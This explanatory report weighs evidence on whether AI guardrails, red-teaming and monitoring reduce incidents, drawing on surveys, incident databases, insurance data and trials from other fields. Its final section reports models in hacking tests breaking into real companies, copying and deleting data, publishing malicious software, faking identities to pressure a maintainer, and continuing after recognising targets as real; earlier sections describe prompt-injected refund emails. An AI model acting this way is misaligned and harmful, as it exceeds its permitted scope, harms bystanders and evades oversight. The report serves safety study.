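Pitts (2026), in *2026 Research*, reports on a survey by Teleport, which sells access controls. In it, 76% of organisations that gave AI systems too much access had incidents, compared with 17% of those that gave AI only the access it needed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* quotes Teleport's report as calling this the "single most predictive factor" in the survey.

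This is the strongest association in any of the surveys, and there is good reason to expect a real effect, because an agent that cannot issue refunds cannot be tricked into issuing them. But the size of the difference is doubtful. The rates appear to include suspected incidents, since only 35% of all respondents had a confirmed one. Managers who had just dealt with an incident may also have been more likely to decide that the AI had too much access.

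The survey also found that organisations that were confident about their AI had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. Pitts suggests that confident organisations are more likely to run complex agents without properly securing them. Organisations that give AI broad access may also run more complex agents, so some of their extra incidents could come from the work the agents do. In any case, the survey compared access limits, which a deployer can set without buying a guardrail or hiring a red team.

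The consulting company Infosys surveyed 1,502 executives and scored their companies against its own standards for responsible AI. Infosys' *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (2025) reports that "leaders" lost an average of $10,700 per AI project to incidents, 39% less than the $17,600 lost by other companies. Only 25 companies qualified as leaders, so a few large losses could change the result. The score also combines many practices, including staff oversight and data management, and does not isolate the use of outside tools.

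In a survey of 975 senior executives by the consulting firm EY (2025), 99% reported that their organisation had lost money to AI-related risks, which leaves almost no organisations without losses for comparison. EY also says companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees see "far fewer risks", but this too is based on executives' descriptions of their own companies.

Such descriptions can be unreliable. In a survey of more than 650 security leaders, 90% said they could see where their organisation used AI, yet 59% confirmed or suspected that staff were using AI tools without approval (Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026)). Executives are unlikely to know about incidents involving AI tools they don't know are in use.

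### Incident databases

Public databases collect incidents from many organisations, so they don't rely on a single company's account. One of the largest, the AI Incident Database, draws mainly on news reports. These databases can show what kinds of harm occur, but not whether safety tools reduce them.

Incident databases can't settle this question, mainly because they don't count the systems in use. If a database lists 10 incidents at companies with guardrails and 40 at companies without, the guardrails may work well, or there may be four times as many companies without them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. For most kinds of harm, there are no public figures for the amount of use.

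Even the number of entries can be misleading. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Those from 2024 each described one case, but those from 2025 covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases, because a few described large groups of users. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold.

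News coverage also affects which incidents appear in the databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, notes that they miss unreported cases and contain too many involving large, English-speaking companies. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a single prolific contributor often submits many of the reports about an incident, and one contributor described stopping when the articles became repetitive or time ran out. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that organisations define and classify incidents differently, which makes cases hard to compare.

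*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found that the databases also lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools an agent used. Researchers therefore usually can't tell whether a guardrail was present, was set to block attacks, or flagged the attack that caused the harm.

Incidents that a company catches early are especially likely to be missing from the AI Incident Database. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied 480 cases from the database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). Companies probably catch many more incidents and fix them without telling the press. A company with a good monitoring tool could therefore appear in the database less often than a company without one, even if both had the same number of incidents.

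Mumtaz and colleagues also found that 87.5% of the internally detected cases at least partly met the EU AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the other cases. This is weak evidence that monitoring improves how companies manage AI, because the researchers treated how an incident was discovered as one sign of compliance. Internally detected cases were therefore more likely to be counted as compliant.

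### Insurance claims and developers' own figures

Insurance claims could eventually provide better evidence, because an insurer can record each customer's protections and the cost of each claim. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, say incident data is still scarce and insurers lack mature tables of how often AI failures lead to claims. They recommend discounts for customers with stronger safeguards, and expect early audits to help insurers learn which controls reduce losses. For now, a discount would mainly reflect an insurer's technical judgement.

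Trout works for AIUC, the start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, and the report includes AIUC's attempt to measure incidents relative to the use of AI. The incident index combines news reports of incidents and lawsuits with figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about misuse of their services. The usage index combines measures such as the number of chatbot users and business spending on AI models. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

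The fall is encouraging, but the estimate is rough. The ratio still fell when AIUC removed any single source of data, but it rose sharply when AIUC removed both the news reports and the lawsuits, partly because the companies had published little data for 2023. Trout and colleagues also suspect that news coverage misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes more routine.

The developers' figures come from real use, but they are evidence about the developers' own safeguards, not third-party tools. From 2024 to 2025, a measure of OpenAI's content moderation that includes notices received and actions taken rose 5.1-fold. Daily messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so moderation activity per message fell by about 12%. Users may have misused ChatGPT less often, or OpenAI may have detected a smaller share of the misuse. Anthropic's figures include account bans, which may prevent harm or come after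 it.

### Why buyers and non-buyers are hard to compare

Even with better records, comparing companies that buy safety tools with those that don't would not show whether the tools reduce incidents, because the two groups differ in other ways. A careful retailer might buy a filter, train its clerks and bar its AI agent from handling large refunds. It would probably have fewer incidents than a careless retailer even if the filter did nothing.

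The opposite can also happen, because some companies buy tools after an incident. IBM found that more than half of the breached organisations planned to invest in AI security and governance tools. Suppose 100 shops each have a 10% chance of a serious incident every year. Ten have one this year and buy a filter. Even if the filter does nothing, only about one of those ten will have another incident next year, so a before-and-after study would show a fall of about 90%.

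Companies also make several changes at once. The shop might install a filter in the same month that it switches models and starts requiring a clerk to approve refunds above $100. If its incidents then fell by half, it could not tell how much the filter had contributed. In *RAIL Guard*'s tests without a guardrail, GPT-5.3 took unsafe actions in 16.8% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 8.0%. Switching between those models would have made more difference than adding the text check, which lowered the average by 2.5 percentage points.

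Serious incidents are also rare, though they can be expensive. The average breach involving AI cost $5.33 million in IBM's study (Joos, 2026, *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*). A company would learn very little from one year without such a breach, since it would probably have avoided one anyway.

A study would need many companies to detect even a large benefit. If a share p₁ of companies without the tool have a serious incident in a year, and a share p₂ of those with it do, the number of companies needed in each group is roughly

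n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If an outside tool cut a company's yearly risk of an incident by 40%, from 4% to 2.4%, a study would need about 1,900 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Smaller incidents are more common, but one company's count still varies by chance. Suppose the shop had four bad refunds from prompt injection last month, then bought a filter and had two this month. Even if the filter did nothing, six incidents would split at least this favourably about a third of the time.

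### How better detection can hide an improvement

Many safety tools include monitoring, so they can reveal incidents that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Suppose the shop's agent causes 20 incidents in the year before the shop buys such a tool and 12 in the year after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 20 | 12 |
| Share detected | 25% | 75% |
| Recorded incidents | 5 | 9 |

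The true number of incidents fell by 40%, but the recorded number rose by 80%. Anyone who looked only at the shop's records would conclude that the tool had made things worse.

The number of recorded incidents is the true number multiplied by the share detected. That share tripled, so recorded incidents would have fallen only if true incidents had dropped by more than two-thirds, to six or fewer.

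Recorded incidents can also fall when actual incidents do not. If clerks trusted the new filter so much that they stopped checking refunds, the share of incidents detected might fall from 25% to 10%. The agent could still cause 20 incidents a year, but the shop would record two instead of five, and a vendor might present the shop as a success.

Many companies are probably poor at detecting incidents to begin with. Trout and colleagues note that failing agents often produce plausible but wrong results instead of crashing. In a survey described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish an AI agent's activity from a person's. Such an organisation might blame a clerk for a refund that its agent issued.

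In an Infosys survey, companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI reported 16% higher losses from incidents than companies with smaller teams. Infosys suggests that larger teams detect more incidents and also oversee more AI projects. The number of projects could explain the whole difference, because companies with larger teams ran at least 24% more projects on average, so their losses per project were probably lower.

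A deployer that keeps its old logs can correct for some of this bias by running the new detector on last year's activity. In the example above, a detector that finds 75% of incidents would find 15 of last year's 20 and 9 of this year's 12, so the comparison would show the true 40% fall. This works only if the detector is equally good at finding old and new incidents and the old logs contain enough detail.

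### Guardrails that only watch

A guardrail in monitoring mode does not block anything, so it matters how many customers use theirs that way. Adrian Sanabria, who hosts Enterprise Security Weekly, a podcast published by the security news site SC World, recalls vendors saying at RSAC, a large security conference, that "all of their customers were in monitor mode" and that nobody was using blocking successfully or at scale. His account appears in the show notes for the episode *The State of AI in SecOps, the Unintended Consequences of Vulnmaxxing*.

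Sanabria did not name the vendors or say how many there were, and the remark was not based on a survey. The news site CyberMaterial later repeated it, but changed "all" to "primarily", writing that vendors' customers operate "primarily" in monitoring mode. CyberMaterial added no new data, so the two versions count as one piece of evidence.

The remark still deserves some weight, because vendors have little reason to make up a claim that makes their products look less useful. But it probably does not describe the whole market. The data company Databricks sets its guardrails to block by default, with logging as an option. ServiceNow, which sells business-process software, leaves its guardrails off by default because they may raise false alarms, and lets customers choose between blocking and logging. These defaults do not show what customers eventually choose.

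Some customers may also still be in monitoring mode, since deployers often start there. *Rolling Out AI Gateway Guardrails* (Lin, 2026) advises them to turn on blocking for a small part of their traffic first, so a company might be in monitoring mode in March and blocking attacks by June.

Monitoring can still reduce harm if someone acts on the alerts in time, for example by cancelling a refund before the money leaves the shop's account. If nobody reads the alerts until the end of the month, the guardrail will record losses but not prevent them. In that case, a shop with 20 actual incidents a year would record 15 instead of five if detection rose from 25% to 75%, with no change in the harm to the shop or its customers.

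If most customers use monitoring mode, a working product would also look almost useless in a comparison of buyers and non-buyers. Suppose a guardrail prevents 40% of serious incidents in blocking mode and none in monitoring mode, and only a fifth of its customers use blocking. Across all customers, it would prevent 8% of serious incidents. If companies without the tool had a 4% yearly risk of a serious incident, a study would need more than 56,000 companies in each group to detect that difference, compared with 1,900 if every customer used blocking. Researchers would need to record when each customer turned blocking on, because that could be months after they bought the tool.

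## What have studies in other fields found about outside audits and security products?

Researchers in other fields have made the kind of comparison that is missing for AI safety tools. In India, an experiment changed who chose and paid environmental auditors. The auditors then reported much more honestly, and factories polluted less. In California, random safety inspections reduced workplace injuries. At a large American hospital system, a widely sold form of phishing training made little difference. Insurers have also matched companies' security measures to their claims, but those studies can't separate a measure's effect from the general carefulness of the companies that use it.

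### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories, most of them in textiles. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new audit system, and the rest kept the old one.

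Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings most closely matched those of the colleges earned more.

Under the old system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. That was usually less than the cost of taking the required samples, so some auditors probably never took them. The table shows the share of readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

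| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors in the old system reported only 7% of plants above the limit for particles, but 59% were above it in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits in the old system, compared with about 5% in the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than a better choice of firms.

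About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the gap, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

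The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, since plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. When a plant's reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time. The experiment lasted only two years, and checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

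The researchers could measure the auditors' honesty by having a second team take the same reading at the same spot. AI deployers could easily do the same by having a second firm rerun a random fifth of the first firm's attacks on a saved copy of the deployer's agent, which, unlike a factory's smoke, wouldn't change between tests. This would expose a tester who invented results, but not one who avoided difficult attacks. Gujarat's auditors had to measure a fixed list of pollutants, but nobody has a complete list of the ways an agent can fail, so the second firm would also need to try some attacks of its own.

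Random assignment and central payment would be harder to copy, because they need someone with authority over many companies. An insurer, a certification scheme or a large online marketplace could collect a fee from each shop and assign testers at random. Someone would also have to act on bad reports, or honest testing might improve the reports without changing the shops' agents.

### Safety inspections in California

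California's workplace safety agency chooses some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs.

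Without random selection, inspected workplaces can look more dangerous than others even if inspections help, because inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint. AISP (2014), a social-policy research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that standard comparisons can be highly inaccurate in such cases, even after statistical adjustment. The same problem arises in studies of AI filters when deployers buy them after an incident.

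The injury data came from the workers' compensation system, according to HealthDay's *Workplace inspections reduce job injuries and related costs*. The researchers therefore had one source for both groups and didn't have to rely on each employer's own count. AI deployers have no equivalent source of incident records. A payment company's records, for example, would cover refunds at many shops in a single format, but they wouldn't show which refunds an agent had issued by mistake.

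The result is also better evidence for inspection backed by law than for testing that a company buys, because a government inspector can order repairs and impose fines, while a company can ignore its red team's findings.

### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers buy training that sends staff fake phishing emails and shows a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. The hospital system randomly divided them into five groups. Employees who clicked saw a different version of a lesson in each of four groups, based on material from the security company Proofpoint, and only an error page in the fifth.

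On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email made far more difference. When the message was about resetting an Outlook password, 1.8% of recipients clicked, compared with 30.8% when it was about vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would have seen clicks fall by more than 90%, even if the training did nothing. Similarly, a vendor that tests an AI agent before and after installing its filter can measure an improvement that the filter didn't cause if the second set of attacks is weaker.

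Staff ended more than half of the lesson sessions within ten seconds and completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who had left one unfinished. The lesson may have helped them, or people who finish lessons may be more careful anyway.

Ho and colleagues suggest that this lack of attention helps explain why earlier laboratory studies found larger benefits. Laboratory volunteers may spend several minutes on training that busy staff close immediately.

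The trial covered one organisation and counted clicks on fake emails, not real breaches. The control group may also have learned something from the error page. But Ho and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial that was also disappointing. It involved 14,000 employees of another organisation and found no benefit from such training and some evidence of harm.

Fake emails made the outcome easy to measure, because the same click counted as a failure in every group and software recorded it. The shop could similarly put fake emails containing injected instructions in its agent's inbox, link them to dummy orders and count the refunds the agent tries to issue. It could also send each email to two identical copies of the agent, one with a filter and one without, which is impossible with employees. But like the phishing trial, this would measure responses to the testers' attacks, not losses to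 real criminals.

### Insurers' studies of security controls

Insurance claims record real losses. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims and reported incidents. For each security control, it divided the incident rate of companies without the control by the rate of companies with it, so a ratio of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often.

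| Control | Ratio | Companies using it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically enforcing secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managing administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced protection software on individual devices | 2.23 | 82% |
| Sending staff fake phishing emails at least yearly | 1.76 | 89% |
| Requiring a second proof of identity for remote login | 1.25 | Not reported |
| Requiring a second proof of identity for administrators | 0.85 | Not reported |

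Enforcing secure settings has by far the highest ratio, but only 4% of companies didn't do it. About 9.6% of all the companies had an incident. If these figures cover the same companies, the ratio implies that about 45% of those that didn't enforce secure settings had an incident, compared with 8% of the rest. Companies without such a common control probably lack other protections too. Marsh McLennan looked at each control separately, so the ratio also includes the effects of those other gaps.

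The last row shows why these ratios don't measure cause and effect. Companies that asked administrators for a second proof of identity were more likely to have incidents. It's more plausible that companies that attract more attacks are more likely to require the second proof, or that the difference is due to chance, than that the requirement causes incidents.

The ratio for fake phishing emails means that companies using them had 43% fewer incidents than companies that didn't, which also looks like a large difference beside the hospital trial's result. The two aren't directly comparable, because everyone in the trial received the fake emails and only the lesson varied. Still, if the lessons reduced clicks by only 1.7 percentage points, much of the 43% probably comes from other differences between the companies.

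Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious cyber incident. This finding has the same limitation, because rehearsals mainly prepare staff for what to do after a breach, and careful companies may hold more of them. Marsh suggests that planning also encourages better security habits.

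The same research offers a rough parallel to AI guardrails in monitoring mode. It covered software that detects attacks on laptops and other devices. Companies that set this software to block attacks were less likely to be breached, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). Blocking probably helps, but companies confident enough to turn it on may also have more skilled security staff.

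*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies of many security controls. Attack surface management, which means finding and reducing the systems that attackers can reach, was consistently the most effective. Installing security updates quickly came second. Both measures remove openings instead of detecting attacks, much as a refund limit does for the shop's agent. Woods and Seymour were both affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer.

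Claims are useful for research because each one has a date, and someone outside the company has examined it. AI insurers could do similar studies, but they should check each guardrail's settings instead of relying on a questionnaire, because applicants know their answers can affect their premiums. The results would still be correlations unless the insurer also varied something at random.

### Trials that AI deployers could run

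The shop could run a randomised trial by itself. It could randomly assign each email sender to one of two groups, with the guardrail blocking attacks in one group and only recording them in the other. A clerk who didn't know the groups would check every refund before the money left the shop's account, and so would catch bad refunds equally well in both. The shop could then measure the guardrail's effect by counting the bad refunds its agent tried to issue, without paying the fraudsters.

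Suppose 100 injected emails arrive each month, 50 in each group, and the agent would obey half of them. The shop should see about 25 attempted bad refunds in the recording group. If the guardrail catches 90% of attacks, and the ones it misses are as likely to fool the agent as any others, there should be two or three in the blocking group. One month would be enough to detect such a large difference. A shop that receives two injected emails a month would need to pool its results with other shops.

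A guardrail vendor could organise a larger trial among customers that are still in monitoring mode. It could randomly assign each customer a date to switch to blocking, then compare customers that have switched with those still waiting in the same month. Every customer would already have the same detection software, so switching wouldn't reveal incidents that had previously gone unnoticed. An outside researcher should assign the dates and count the incidents, because the vendor has an interest in the result.

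An insurer could offer a free guardrail to a random half of its customers and compare claims between the two halves. It would have to include customers that refused the offer, since otherwise the comparison would partly reflect how careful the companies are. Including them makes the effect harder to detect. Suppose the guardrail prevents 40% of serious incidents, but only 30% of customers accept it and nobody else has one. Claims would fall by only 12%. With a 4% yearly risk, the insurer would need about 25,000 companies in each half. Few insurers could enroll that many companies using AI agents, so a trial that counts smaller, more frequent losses is more realistic.

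### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI products change faster than factories or phishing training. During an eight-month trial, a vendor might retrain its filter several times, and the company using it might replace its model. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair if both groups change models on the same day and face the same new attacks, but the result may apply to a product no longer on sale. Shorter trials, repeated after major updates, would be more useful than a single long one.

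Attackers can also distort a trial by responding to defences. A fraudster whose email is blocked may open a new account, land in the unprotected group and succeed there. This would increase the difference between the groups even though the guardrail had only moved the fraud. The shop could reduce the problem by keeping accounts that share an address or payment card in the same group. A trial across many shops could have a similar problem if criminals moved to shops without the guardrail. The measured benefit would then shrink once every shop had one.

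Harm from an AI agent is also harder to define than pollution, which has units and legal limits. People may disagree about whether an agent's advice was misleading or a disclosure was harmful. A trial can avoid many of these disputes by counting something narrow, such as refunds that break the shop's written rules, but its result would then apply only to that kind of harm.

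## Can outside testing itself cause incidents?

Outside testing can cause incidents, and did so repeatedly in 2026. AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests run by Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for AI laboratories before release. The test environments were supposed to be offline, but a setup error connected them to the internet. These cases count as incidents, unlike most faults found in testing, because the models reached companies that had nothing to do with the tests.

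### How the Irregular incidents came to light

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic began checking its own tests after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had entered Hugging Face's systems. In that separate case, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through an unknown software flaw, whereas Irregular's environments were already open.

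According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and had found three incidents by July 24. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the incidents occurred in six of those runs. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

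While collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic later discovered that its search had missed some runs with internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed on September 9. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of tests and training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents, now covering seven runs, and no others as severe.

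| Model | What it did | After signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems when it could not abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, entered a company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Continued |
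| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application | Stopped |

The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anyone watching them live would have had plenty of time to step in.

### How the companies divided responsibility

Irregular and Anthropic both contributed to the failure. Irregular built the environments and chose the fictional company name that matched a real website. In its prompt, Anthropic incorrectly told Claude that it had no internet access, and did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. It acknowledged that either company could have caught the problem by checking the connection beforehand or reviewing the logs more thoroughly. It also said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

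In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Irregular and the laboratories hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Each side could therefore have expected something different from tests that often use the internet. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the tests had run without configured isolation controls and that Irregular corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

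Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, focuses on the case in which a fictional name also belonged to a real website. The exercise simulated a malicious employee trying to steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers usually check that a fictional name is unused, but the real website was obscure and they missed it. The instructions gave the model the internal addresses of its target, and in the vast majority of runs it stayed inside the simulation.

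Irregular also explains why nobody noticed the intrusions sooner. They happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the company typically runs thousands of simulations for a client within 48 to 72 hours. Ordinary monitoring software was little help because it flags most of what a model is supposed to do in a hacking test.

These are good reasons for missing one bad run among thousands, but they don't explain the open connection. Trying to load an outside website before the first run would probably have revealed it. The low rate is also less comforting over many runs. At one intrusion per 10,000 runs, 5,000 independent simulations would have a 39% chance of producing at least one.

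### From misunderstanding to misalignment

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Claude's prompt was false, and in its written reasoning Claude often described the real internet as part of a simulation.

By September, Anthropic had concluded that the behaviour was misaligned. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

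The new judgement drew on experiments in which researchers restarted the models from different points in the original runs and edited the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, it mentioned possible harm more often in its written reasoning, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the original evidence, without the rest of the run, the copies were much more likely to identify the systems as real.

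Anthropic calls this fault biased reasoning, because the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. The second fault it identified was recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even when doing so could cause harm.

The experiments also weakened an encouraging finding from July. Of the three models described then, only the newest, the research model, stopped after recognising a real target, and Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. When researchers reran parts of the research model's attack, the model usually continued.

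Later models seem to be safer. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so roughly 30% of the time.

Irregular and Google viewed the models' behaviour differently. Irregular wrote that the shared-name case showed nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website was so poorly protected that most leading models could break into it. The weak protection explains how Opus 4.7 got in, but not why it continued after it had identified the company as real in its reasoning. Google did not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned and said the model stopped after determining that the systems belonged to real companies, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

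The setup error and the models' conduct both mattered. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. Once the connection was open, the amount of harm depended on whether and when the model stopped.

### Which cases involved Irregular

News reports in the summer of 2026 described a series of apparently separate break-ins by different companies' models. Statements from the companies show that four of the five cases below had the same supplier.

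| Developer of the models | Who ran the test | Internet access | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular | By mistake | July 30 and September 9 |
| OpenAI | Irregular | By mistake | August 4 |
| Meta | Irregular | By mistake | August 5 |
| Google | Irregular | By mistake | September 18 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | UK AISI | Intended | August 4 |

OpenAI (2026) and Meta both named Irregular. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by the firm, in a statement quoted by the Pakistani newspaper The News. Google referred only to a "training partner", but Irregular confirmed to Sabin that Gemini's break-ins involved the same security issues as the other incidents. In one break-in, Gemini guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two, it used login details left in public repositories.

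Irregular says all the incidents came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its first three involved a different one. Most likely, Irregular used the shared-name scenario with several labs' models, and the other incidents came from different scenarios with the same open connection. If so, a single underlying problem affected more than one of Irregular's tests.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that because the incidents share a cause, one misconfigured environment, they mainly reflect how laboratories manage a supplier. They would mainly reflect the models' abilities if four laboratories had independently lost control of their models. This usefully corrects the early news reports. Constantin also says that a model attacking within what it takes to be an exercise is doing what the exercise asked, but Anthropic's experiments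 with Mythos 5 show that this excuse doesn't always hold.

### Tests with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute's case had a different cause. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in which the institute deliberately gave models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking requests. No model escaped from its test environment.

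UK AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said some attempts failed only because a person was alert.

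These rates are far higher than Irregular's, but the two aren't directly comparable because UK AISI counted lesser actions as well as break-ins and set a very difficult task. In some runs, an error in the instructions made it look as if the task could only be completed by going outside the permitted systems. UK AISI thinks the error encouraged this behaviour but wasn't the only cause, since some models also did this in runs with correct instructions.

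The prompt listed the networks that the models could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it did not specify how the models could use the internet. The unauthorised activity began on July 25. UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself, and it noticed the activity on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. It stopped the tests within about an hour.

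A check of the network connection would have prevented Irregular's incidents. UK AISI's network was working as planned, so preventing its incident would have required tighter limits on what the models could reach, clearer instructions, or someone watching.

### Why testing is riskier than ordinary use

To test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a laboratory has to turn off the filters that would normally block one. When Anthropic did this, the test environment was almost the only protection left. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". Anthropic later tested the filters from one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, on the three main incidents and found that they would have blocked all three.

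An open internet connection was less dangerous when models were worse at hacking. Irregular had earlier tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and concluded that neither posed a significant risk as a hacking tool. UK AISI says it had once judged the risk of allowing internet access acceptable, and did not review that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

The tests also reward persistence. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find a way around obstacles, and testers run the exercise many times. When the intended target is offline or the task has no solution, a persistent model will often look elsewhere.

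### The risk of sharing a supplier

A shared supplier makes it more likely that several laboratories will have problems at the same time. Suppose four laboratories each use a different testing firm, and each firm independently has a 5% chance per year of leaving an environment open. The annual chance that at least one laboratory is affected is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, and the chance that all four are affected is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. If all four use the same firm and the same environment, both chances are 5%.

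The average number of affected laboratories is the same whether they share a supplier or use separate ones, so sharing doesn't necessarily cause more failures. A single repair also protects every client, and a firm with several large clients can afford better security than four small firms can. But one mistake at a shared supplier can affect most of the industry.

A vendor that serves several laboratories can also harm the same bystander more than once. According to Irregular, different models targeted the website that shared the fictional company's name, and the case involved several of its clients. A laboratory with its own supplier would probably have used a different fictional name.

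Models can use what other laboratories' models leave behind. During the UK AISI test, one model left accounts and instructions in public places, and later models found and used them. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed. An evaluator that tests many companies' models with the same internet access has to prevent this kind of reuse as well as direct attacks.

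A shared supplier also knows about problems that its clients might prefer to announce themselves. Anthropic contacted Irregular on July 27, Irregular told OpenAI on July 29, and Irregular says it had notified every relevant laboratory by the end of the month. But when asked in early August whether other clients were affected, Irregular said its investigation was continuing and it could not give more details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google did not publicly confirm its incidents until September 18.

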